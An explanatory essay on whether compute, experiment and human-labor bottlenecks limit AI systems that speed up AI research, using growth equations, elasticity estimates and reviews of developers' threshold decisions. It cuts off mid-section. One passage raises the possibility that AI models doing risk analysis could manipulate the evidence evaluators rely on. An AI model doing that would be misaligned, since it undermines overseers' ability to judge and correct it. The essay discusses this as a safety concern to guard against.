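# Compute and experiment bottlenecks, and the cost of failing to detect AI that speeds up AI research

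## What is the dispute about?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments, filter training data and grade the output of other models, and with each generation they take on tasks that people used to do. Some researchers expect this to make AI progress faster and faster. Others expect the acceleration to run into limits, above all a shortage of computing power, or compute. The disagreement matters for safety because a developer may wait to apply some of its strictest safeguards until it judges that its models greatly speed up AI research, and its judgment can be wrong.

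Suppose a company's newest model doubles the speed of its research. The company now makes two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in each calendar year, so its speed of progress is 2. A team at the company evaluates the model by surveying some colleagues and giving the model a set of test tasks, and reports no significant effect on research. Managers accept the report, and work continues at double speed under precautions meant for the old speed.

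The case is invented, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may have come close to it in 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A small METR team also spent eleven weeks studying the company's pace of progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other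 companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Designations, and missed ones

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. A designation is the developer's formal finding that a model has reached that threshold. A missed designation is a false negative, where the developer concludes that a model lacks a capability it has.

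The consequences of a designation depend on the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research that a doubled pace of AI progress can meet. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems, and data that does not belong in training. It also plans to pursue unconventional security projects against the best-resourced attackers, test systematically how its models behave, and publish reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed. A developer that fails to make the designation when it should has no finding that obliges it to take any of these steps.

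A developer may do some of the work without finding that its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. The company explained that ruling out the threshold had become harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it liked. By April it had also launched the security projects. Failing to detect a crossing therefore does less harm when a developer acts early than when it waits for a finding.

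A developer can miss research uplift, the increase in research output that comes from using AI in the work, without being grossly careless. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A survey like that could easily have missed a doubling of research output. The report's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. METR still accepted that the risk from those models was very low, partly because other evidence had come in since the report.

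### Why the error might grow

The model that speeds up research also helps to build its successor, which may speed up research more. If the company in the example stays at double speed, it makes three years of progress in eighteen months, and anyone who assumes the old pace is wrong by a year and a half. If its speed instead rises by half every six months, from 2 to 3 to 4.5 times the old pace, it makes 4.75 years of progress in the same period, and the error is more than three years. These numbers are made up, but they show why people who worry about missed designations worry so much about feedback. Even a steady speed-up widens the gap between what the company has and what its safeguards assume, and feedback widens it faster.

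A software-only feedback loop occurs when AI improves the software behind the AI that does the research, with no added hardware. In 1964, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed the modern version of this idea. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should begin now. Toner and colleagues infer that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

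Workshop participants also discussed how acceleration affects oversight. As AI does more of the research, people understand less of it and have less time to notice a dangerous ability or a model with unintended goals. Anthropic's policy gives another reason to treat research as a special case, because faster AI progress could very quickly bring on the other dangers it lists, such as help with making biological weapons. By the time a developer reassesses the risks, AI systems may also be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. Anthropic warns that evaluators should then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

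### The skeptical reply

Skeptics can accept that AI helps researchers and still doubt that this help can build on itself for long. If they are right, a missed designation does less harm than calculated above. They make three claims that people often treat as one.

One argument is that a shortage of compute would limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets it out, although its author ends up unconvinced. Machine learning researchers find out what works by running experiments, which use compute, so past a certain point adding AI researchers doesn't help without more compute. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more experiments. The supply of chips depends on factories, electricity and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,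 2026) cites an estimate that the stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, but a company can't expand its data centers as quickly as it can upgrade all its AI researchers with a better model.

Time is a separate constraint, because a training run has to finish before anyone can learn from it, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation. They discuss it mainly as an obstacle in fields outside AI, where tests can be slow and physical, but the same logic applies to long training runs. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for a result before it can design experiments that depend on it.

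The remaining claim is that human work will limit how fast research can go. AI might write all the code and still be poor at choosing which research program to pursue. If AI does half of a ten-day project instantly, the project still takes five days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Toner and colleagues describe a variant in which, each time AI takes over a task, researchers discover that further progress needs some new contribution from them.

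Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait for results, and a company with tireless AI researchers and instant experiments might still lack anyone with the judgment to pick the right question. Skeptics are right that there is a limit if even one of the claims is true, but how tight the limit is and how soon a company would hit it depend on which one.

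### What goes into AI research

Cunningham and colleagues trace how several inputs to AI research combine. Human labor is the work of scientists and engineers. AI labor depends on how capable the models are and how much compute the company uses to run them. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas. Data includes the text that models learn from and the practice tasks that developers build for them. AI can help supply this data. One company employee at the 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

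Much of the progress from this research is in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company can use such gains to train equally capable models with less compute, or to train more capable models with the same compute.

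AI companies use compute in three ways, and the differences matter throughout the argument. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a finished model. Experimental compute goes into the many trial runs, most of them smaller, that researchers use to decide what to include in the final one. Inference compute runs existing models, whether to serve customers or to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. That balance may be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without a starting figure, outsiders cannot tell whether that share is now large. The three uses compete, because a chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment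 at the same time.

### Bakers and ovens

Economists describe bottlenecks with two ideas. The first is elasticity, which measures how strongly an output responds to an input. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers, changes nothing else, and produces 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.4.

Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that one is of little use without enough of the other. An extra baker adds a good deal of bread while the ovens are half empty, but next to none once they are full, and the elasticity drops toward zero. Bakers and kneading machines are closer to substitutes, because the owner can make up for having fewer of one by using more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

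Skeptics argue that the compute available for experiments limits AI research, much as ovens limit a bakery's output however many bakers it has. Forethought argues that better algorithms can ease this limit, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether those are the experiments that matter.

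Complements also explain why a huge gain in one input can produce only a modest gain overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. The comparison is rough because volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, but one would expect some such gap if code is only one input to progress. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the speed of research from the productivity of the staff.

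### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. Does AI speed up research at all? Does the speed-up sustain itself, so that progress keeps getting faster even if compute and human labor stay fixed? And how fast can progress get?

If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether improvements in AI feed back strongly enough to sustain an acceleration, and concluded that they do not yet, though the feedback seems to be strengthening. Both findings can be true, because research could double in speed and then stay at that speed. Even full automation would not guarantee a sustained acceleration. In one scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes over more and more of the research, but capabilities still level off early because each round of work yields too little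 to power the next. In another, progress is very rapid even though people remain central to the research.

A cap on speed limits how far an acceleration can go, but it leaves open whether one starts and how far it gets. Most of the proposed caps are also well above the speeds at issue in a missed designation. Forethought uses estimates of σ from other parts of the economy to calculate how fast AI software could improve if compute stayed fixed and AI labor grew without limit. The results range from about twice today's pace to about a hundred times. The cap would rule out the doubling in the opening example only at the very bottom of that range. Someone who knew the cap was ten times today's pace would still have to find out whether the company had already reached double.

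## When does automated research keep accelerating, and when does it fade?

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement takes more work than the last. Research keeps accelerating if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Otherwise, the acceleration fades.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes an imaginary laboratory with no human staff. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because the number of papers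 needed triples with each doubling, while the number of researchers only doubles.

If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month, so progress keeps getting faster. The pace would stay constant if each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the laboratory's workforce also doubles each time.

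### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, here its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, by people or AI. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, the rate rises to only 1.4 times what it was, because the researchers interfere with one another's work.

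The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate on the left and δ · R^λ · A^(−β) on the right. If the research team stays the same size, the software improves by the same percentage every year when β is 0, but its percentage growth rate halves each time the software doubles when β is 1.

Next, let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Writing R as k·A, where k is a constant, gives:

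growth rate of A = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and the acceleration sustains itself. If r equals 1, the software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Researchers can estimate r from human research, before anyone automates it. When efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

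The table below follows two fully automated laboratories through six doublings. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 1.35 times when r is 0.7 and 0.85 times when r is 1.3.

| Software level reached | r = 0.7: days for this doubling | r = 0.7: total days | r = 1.3: days for this doubling | r = 1.3: total days |
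|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4× | 40 | 70 | 26 | 56 |
| 8× | 54 | 125 | 22 | 77 |
| 16× | 73 | 198 | 19 | 96 |
| 32× | 98 | 296 | 16 | 112 |
| 64× | 132 | 429 | 13 | 125 |

At r = 1.3, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 203 days. That cannot happen, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Forethought expects r to fall toward zero as software approaches the physical limits of a fixed stock of hardware, but sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research.

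Progress slows at the laboratory with r = 0.7, but its software still improves 32-fold in under ten months. At the pace Forethought estimated for 2025, about one doubling every six months, the same gain would take two and a half years. The ten-month figure assumes a fast start, in line with Forethought's ballpark suggestion that doublings might take a month or two once AI does all the research. If that is roughly right, a developer that misses the start of a fading acceleration can still be badly wrong about its software's progress within the year.

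A heavier penalty for parallel work makes both the slowdown and the speedup more gradual. With λ at 0.5 and the same values of r, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last when progress is slowing, and 0.92 times as long when it is accelerating. In this model, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply.

### Adding up the loops

The calculation above assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. In a real company, people and AI work together, and better software may make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition. They draw arrows between the inputs and outputs of AI research and assign each arrow an elasticity. Multiplying the elasticities along a feedback loop gives the strength of that loop. If the strengths of all the loops sum to more than 1, the acceleration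 sustains itself with compute and human labor held fixed.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. When software gets 1% better, researchers must produce new improvements more than 1% faster for the growth rate to rise.

Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, existing software directly affects new software improvements, since past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, software affects AI capabilities, which in turn affect new software improvements.

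As an invented example, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, 1% better software raises a capability score by 2%, and a 1% higher score speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8, so progress fades. If a later generation of models is twice as useful to researchers at the same score, the core loop rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.2, and progress accelerates.

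The Jones equation is a special case. Its direct loop has strength 1 − β, and its loop through automated research effort has strength λ, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

A company can also sell access to better models and spend the revenue on chips, which creates further feedback loops. Simply adding the elasticities no longer works, because compute grows along with the software. Cunningham and colleagues instead put the elasticities into a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, is above 1.

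### Why full automation does not settle it

The laboratory whose progress slows is run entirely by AI, so full automation does not, at least in theory, guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected. Automation may give research a large one-time boost, but whether research then keeps accelerating or fades depends on how strong the feedback loops are.

Acceleration can also begin while people still do some of the work. Suppose that 1% better software raises total research effort by only 0.8%, because part of the effort comes from a fixed number of people. Acceleration then sustains itself only if 0.8 × r > 1, so r must be above 1.25. A company with an r of 1.5 would meet that condition well before automating everything, but one with an r of 0.9 would not meet it even with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition of this form in their rough calculation for present-day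 AI, where the break-even point is 15% more research productivity per point on a capability index.

An acceleration that has begun may stop, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely, since AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%. Even if the step needed no compute, the total would fall by only 50%, so little more can be gained until AI can improve the other step too.

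Some components also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double the code's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, for instance in making models cheaper to run. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where checking takes more.

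Evaluators who see progress slow after a burst have reason to find out why. Returns may be falling everywhere, or AI may only have used up the gains in the component that was easiest to improve and not yet improved another. In the second case, progress could accelerate again.

The evaluator also has to measure the abilities that help with AI research. The core loop needs only these, so Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing code, is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything AI does. A developer that judged its models by their usefulness in other kinds of work could miss a narrow acceleration.

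### Estimates of r

The most detailed estimate comes from computer chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing it needed to reach a given playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where developers try out changes. They could estimate the two exponents separately because testing and efficiency had not simply risen in step. Their estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, giving an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

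A cruder method, dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth (55% a year) by growth in the number of tests (23% a year), gives an r of 2.4, about three times the fuller model's 0.83. This shortcut works when efficiency growth has settled at a rate that growth in effort can sustain, which it probably had not here. If r is 0.83, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, far below the 55% observed. Most other estimates of r use only average growth rates, so this gap is a reason to distrust their precision.

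The chess estimate has its own problems. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so causation could run in both directions, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. The estimate also uses an unusual research input, the number of tests run. Tests are experiments, so this r describes the returns to more experimentation, and a company with a fixed number of chips cannot expand experimentation just by adding AI researchers.

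For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the researchers who wrote relevant papers. They had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they started from a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and used that rate to narrow it. The central estimates were all above 1, but in three of the fields the range extended below 1. The fourth field, software for solving logical puzzles known as SAT problems, had an r of 3.5. That figure rests on thin evidence, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the pace of improvement from another paper's statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

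Forethought started from these results and adjusted them by judgment. It reasoned that the efficiency data leave out many gains from techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and that counting these might up to double r. Counting new abilities, and not just old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. Forethought's best guess for r was therefore about 1 to 4, which it then lowered to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for constant hardware.

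In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted papers instead of authors and added language models, the kind of AI most relevant here. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and highest for language models. All three estimates were very uncertain.

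Ho and Whitfill also gathered data on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort, in line with its estimated share of spending. On these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

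Cunningham and colleagues use a similar method to estimate r at about 1, assuming that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. One estimate they collect is 2.5-fold a year for the main phase of training at the largest scale, and another is tenfold a year for all of model development. If research effort still triples each year, these would imply r values of 0.83 and 2.1, respectively.

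| Source | What improved | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (90% range 0.82–2.42) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
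| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | Authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
| Forethought | AI software in general | Judgment, from earlier estimates | About 1–4; about 0.5–2 with constant hardware |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Papers | Central estimates above 1, wide ranges |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96, from their inputs |
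| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and compute at AI companies | About 1 |

The estimates cluster too close to 1 to be strong evidence on whether diminishing returns would stop the feedback, and they count against being certain either way.

### What the counts miss

Research in one field often helps another. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", a technique that Ho and Whitfill trace largely to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the research behind this technique. Adding every vision paper would not fix this, because most have little to do with language models.

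Figures from a single company have the same gap, since OpenAI's researchers also build on academic work. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have. If so, including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. But counting outside ideas may overstate their importance if many of them fail at the scale of the largest models.

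The evidence that research effort matters is weak even in the best-known application of the Jones equation, to US productivity. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed yearly data from 1948 to 2014 and could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that the number of researchers had no effect. The number of researchers and productivity had grown so closely together that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data were about as informative as three independent observations. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if one assumes that the chosen measure of effort drives progress.

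The measures of progress are also coarse. An average growth rate hides any change of pace, and Ho and Whitfill note that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many of the AI estimates track how efficiently developers can *train* a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can *run* the system. Treating the two as equivalent requires assuming that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency.

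None of the estimates from data hold experimental compute fixed, which is their biggest limitation for the present dispute. The computing power available to test ideas grew along with the number of authors and papers, so estimates based on those counts attribute to researchers some progress that the extra compute made possible. The calculations based on company data include compute as part of research effort, but they cover a period when compute was growing fast. In a software-only feedback loop, AI labor grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. An r above 1 would therefore sustain an acceleration only if research effort as a whole kept pace with the software, which it may not do when experiments are scarce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one simple correction for compute's share of spending would bring all their estimates below 1. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 includes a smaller allowance,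 based on judgment rather than measurement. The right allowance depends on how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

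## How much can more AI researchers achieve with a fixed amount of compute?

Suppose a company could run ten times as many AI researchers tomorrow, each as good as its present staff, without taking a single chip away from experiments. Its research would speed up, but probably by much less than ten times. Economists usually estimate the gain with a CES function, a production formula with a constant elasticity of substitution between its inputs. Here the inputs are research labor, L, and experimental compute, K, and the output, Y, is the speed of research:

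Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K, L and Y all equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means research three times as fast as now. The weight α measures how much compute matters today. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute raises the speed by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labor. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and compute and labor are complements.

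If K stays at 1 while L grows, then with ρ = −0.4 the term L^ρ is 0.40 for ten times the labor, 0.16 for a hundred times and 0.004 for a million times. As this term approaches zero, only the compute term remains, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, that limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, and research can't go faster than that however many researchers are added. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

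At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = K^α · L^(1−α), which puts no ceiling on output as L grows. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) applies this version to scientists and compute, and acknowledges that the assumption makes scientists fairly easy to replace.

| Research labor | Speed at σ = 0.71 | Speed at σ = 0.83 | Speed at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10× | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
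| 100× | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000× | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The value of σ has little effect on the labor needed for a modest speed-up but a large effect on the labor needed for a big one. Doubling the speed of research takes 4 times the labor at σ = 1 and 5.2 times at σ = 0.71. A fiftyfold speed-up takes 2,500 times the labor at σ = 1 and is impossible in the other two columns. As σ nears 1, small changes in it also greatly change the ceiling on the speed-up. Forethought puts the ceiling at 32 when σ is 0.83 and at 1,024 when σ is 0.91, and few economic studies could reliably distinguish those two values of σ.

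The table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the penalty for parallel work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes the penalty by raising the whole CES expression to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, the ceiling of 5.7 drops to 2.4 and the ceiling of 32 to 5.7.

### How much weight should compute get?

Forethought assumes equal weights, which can be checked against a company's budget. If an extra million dollars of chips sped up research more than the same amount spent on staff, a company trying to keep its costs down would buy more chips and hire fewer people until the two were equally useful. At that point, as Cunningham and colleagues show, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so α is compute's share of the research budget. Companies may misjudge what they need, but the shares still reflect what they believe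 they need.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. That fits the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute at OpenAI. The figures are much less favorable to AI researchers with that weight:

| With two-thirds of the weight on compute | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 10× labor | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
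| Speed with 100× labor | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Ceiling | 2.8 | 7.6 | none |
| Labor needed to double the speed | 25× | 12× | 8× |

Someone asking whether AI could have doubled the speed of research should therefore check the weight on compute first. Even at σ = 1, the heavier weight raises the labor required from 4 times today's to 8 times. It also makes σ matter at smaller speedups, because the lowest ceiling on research speed is now close to a doubling. With that weight and σ = 0.71, a company would need 25 times its present labor to double its research speed.

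### When would scarce compute stop the feedback?

Whitfill and Wu put the CES formula inside the Jones equation, holding experimental compute fixed and letting the number of AI researchers rise with software efficiency. In this model, whether the feedback loop can keep accelerating indefinitely depends on σ as well as on r, the returns to research.

If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, labor counts only in proportion to its weight and the condition is (1 − α) · r > 1, so r must exceed 2 with equal weights and 3 with two-thirds of the weight on compute. Forethought halves its range for r, which is equivalent to this correction with equal weights.

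If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and acceleration can continue forever only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because then a team of human researchers of constant size could set off an explosion by itself.

That may be a long way off, though. Progress accelerates whenever r times labor's current elasticity is above 1. With equal weights and σ = 0.71, that elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.28 once labor has grown tenfold and 0.14 once it has grown a hundredfold. If r is 3, progress accelerates until labor has grown about sixfold, or about thirtyfold if σ is 0.83. If r is below 2, progress never accelerates at either value of σ.

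### The argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* says that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses evidence from the rest of the economy. It cites *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. According to Epoch, with a σ that low, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch doesn't show the calculation, but the sixfold figure above, which assumes a generous r of 3, is similar.

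Epoch has other reasons to suspect a bottleneck. Of the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Epoch also notes that programming libraries and coding tools had automated a good deal of research work without dramatically speeding up progress. That second point is weaker now, because Epoch made it before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic. Epoch calls all this evidence low-quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. It treats a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

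The manufacturing figure comes from differences in local wages. Plants have a reason to use more machinery per worker where wages are higher, and the strength of their response shows how easily machines replace people. In the final version of their study, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated the elasticity within a typical plant at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, between 0.5 and 0.7, because plants that rely on machinery gain business when wages rise. That range is slightly lower than the number Epoch used and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of only 2 to 5 times today's speed.

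Other economists disagree about the value of σ. Oberfield and Raval list estimates for the United States ranging from 0.5 to 0.9, along with two studies that found values between 1.25 and 1.6. If σ in AI research were as high as those two studies found, there would be no ceiling.

### Does AI research resemble a factory?

Forethought lists many reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. They vary a good deal in strength.

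The least controversial objection concerns extrapolation. Studies of σ typically observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labor by thousands or more. For a twofold change, the three values of σ in the opening table predict almost the same speeds (1.38, 1.40 and 1.41), and the predictions diverge only at larger changes, for which there is no data. This objection lowers confidence in every estimate of the ceiling, high or low, so it gives no reason to think the true ceiling is higher than the formula implies. It also matters less for an uplift of two or three times than for one of a hundred.

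Forethought also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Charles Jones suggests this may be because firms eventually invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might do the same in days or weeks. This argument is weaker against the estimate Epoch used, which comes from Oberfield and Raval. They relied on wage differences that lasted a decade or more, so their estimate already reflects how plants adjust in the long run. Their estimate leaves out the invention of new production methods, but when they allow for that, the elasticity moves closer to 1 without passing it. A laboratory redesigning its research might also need experiments to find out which new methods work.

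Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers will also get smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey by the AI forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how progress would change if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If they are right, better researchers alone could exceed the 5.7-fold ceiling, which an unlimited number of average researchers could only approach.

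Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the reply also depends on an assumption about what intelligence does. If a brilliant researcher can only do what fifty ordinary ones could, intelligence adds to L but doesn't raise the ceiling. Smarter researchers raise the ceiling only if they get more out of each experiment. They probably would, by choosing better questions or stopping hopeless runs early. A machinist can't do much to make one lathe do the work of six, so the comparison with factories probably does understate σ in this respect.

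Forethought's most direct reply is that the ceilings are too low. It considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because an enormous supply of expert labor could improve every part of the software, come up with much better ideas and learn more from small experiments. With equal weights on compute and labor, a ceiling of at least 30 requires a σ of about 0.83 or more. Forethought is inferring σ from a judgment about the ceiling, so a skeptic who doesn't share that judgment won't be persuaded. Forethought admits that a skeptic could simply accept a low maximum speed. The inference also depends on the weights. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, a σ of 0.83 implies a ceiling of only 7.6, which Forethought would consider implausible.

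Its last reply is that the formula may not fit AI research. In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcer input limits output. But a company can improve AI in several ways, such as extrapolating from small experiments, collecting better data or building better tools around an existing model, and it needs only one that doesn't require much compute. This is a good objection to using a single σ for all AI research, and it suggests that researchers would shift toward whatever work extra labor helps most. However, that work must also keep yielding progress. A company that exhausted the methods that need little compute would be left with those that need a lot, and its acceleration would end like one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

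In principle, labor could replace compute completely, so a fixed amount of compute doesn't set an absolute ceiling on what more researchers can achieve. Forethought illustrates this with a thought experiment that it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

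Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. It expects fixed compute to have little effect while labor grows up to a thousandfold, and a large effect by a hundred-thousandfold. This understates the early effect, because a thousand times the labor makes research 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

### What the history of AI implies

The CES formula treats its two inputs symmetrically, which causes problems when it is applied to the past. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and started the current era of AI. Since then, very roughly, the compute available for experiments has grown by a factor of 100 million, and the labor devoted to the most advanced AI by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

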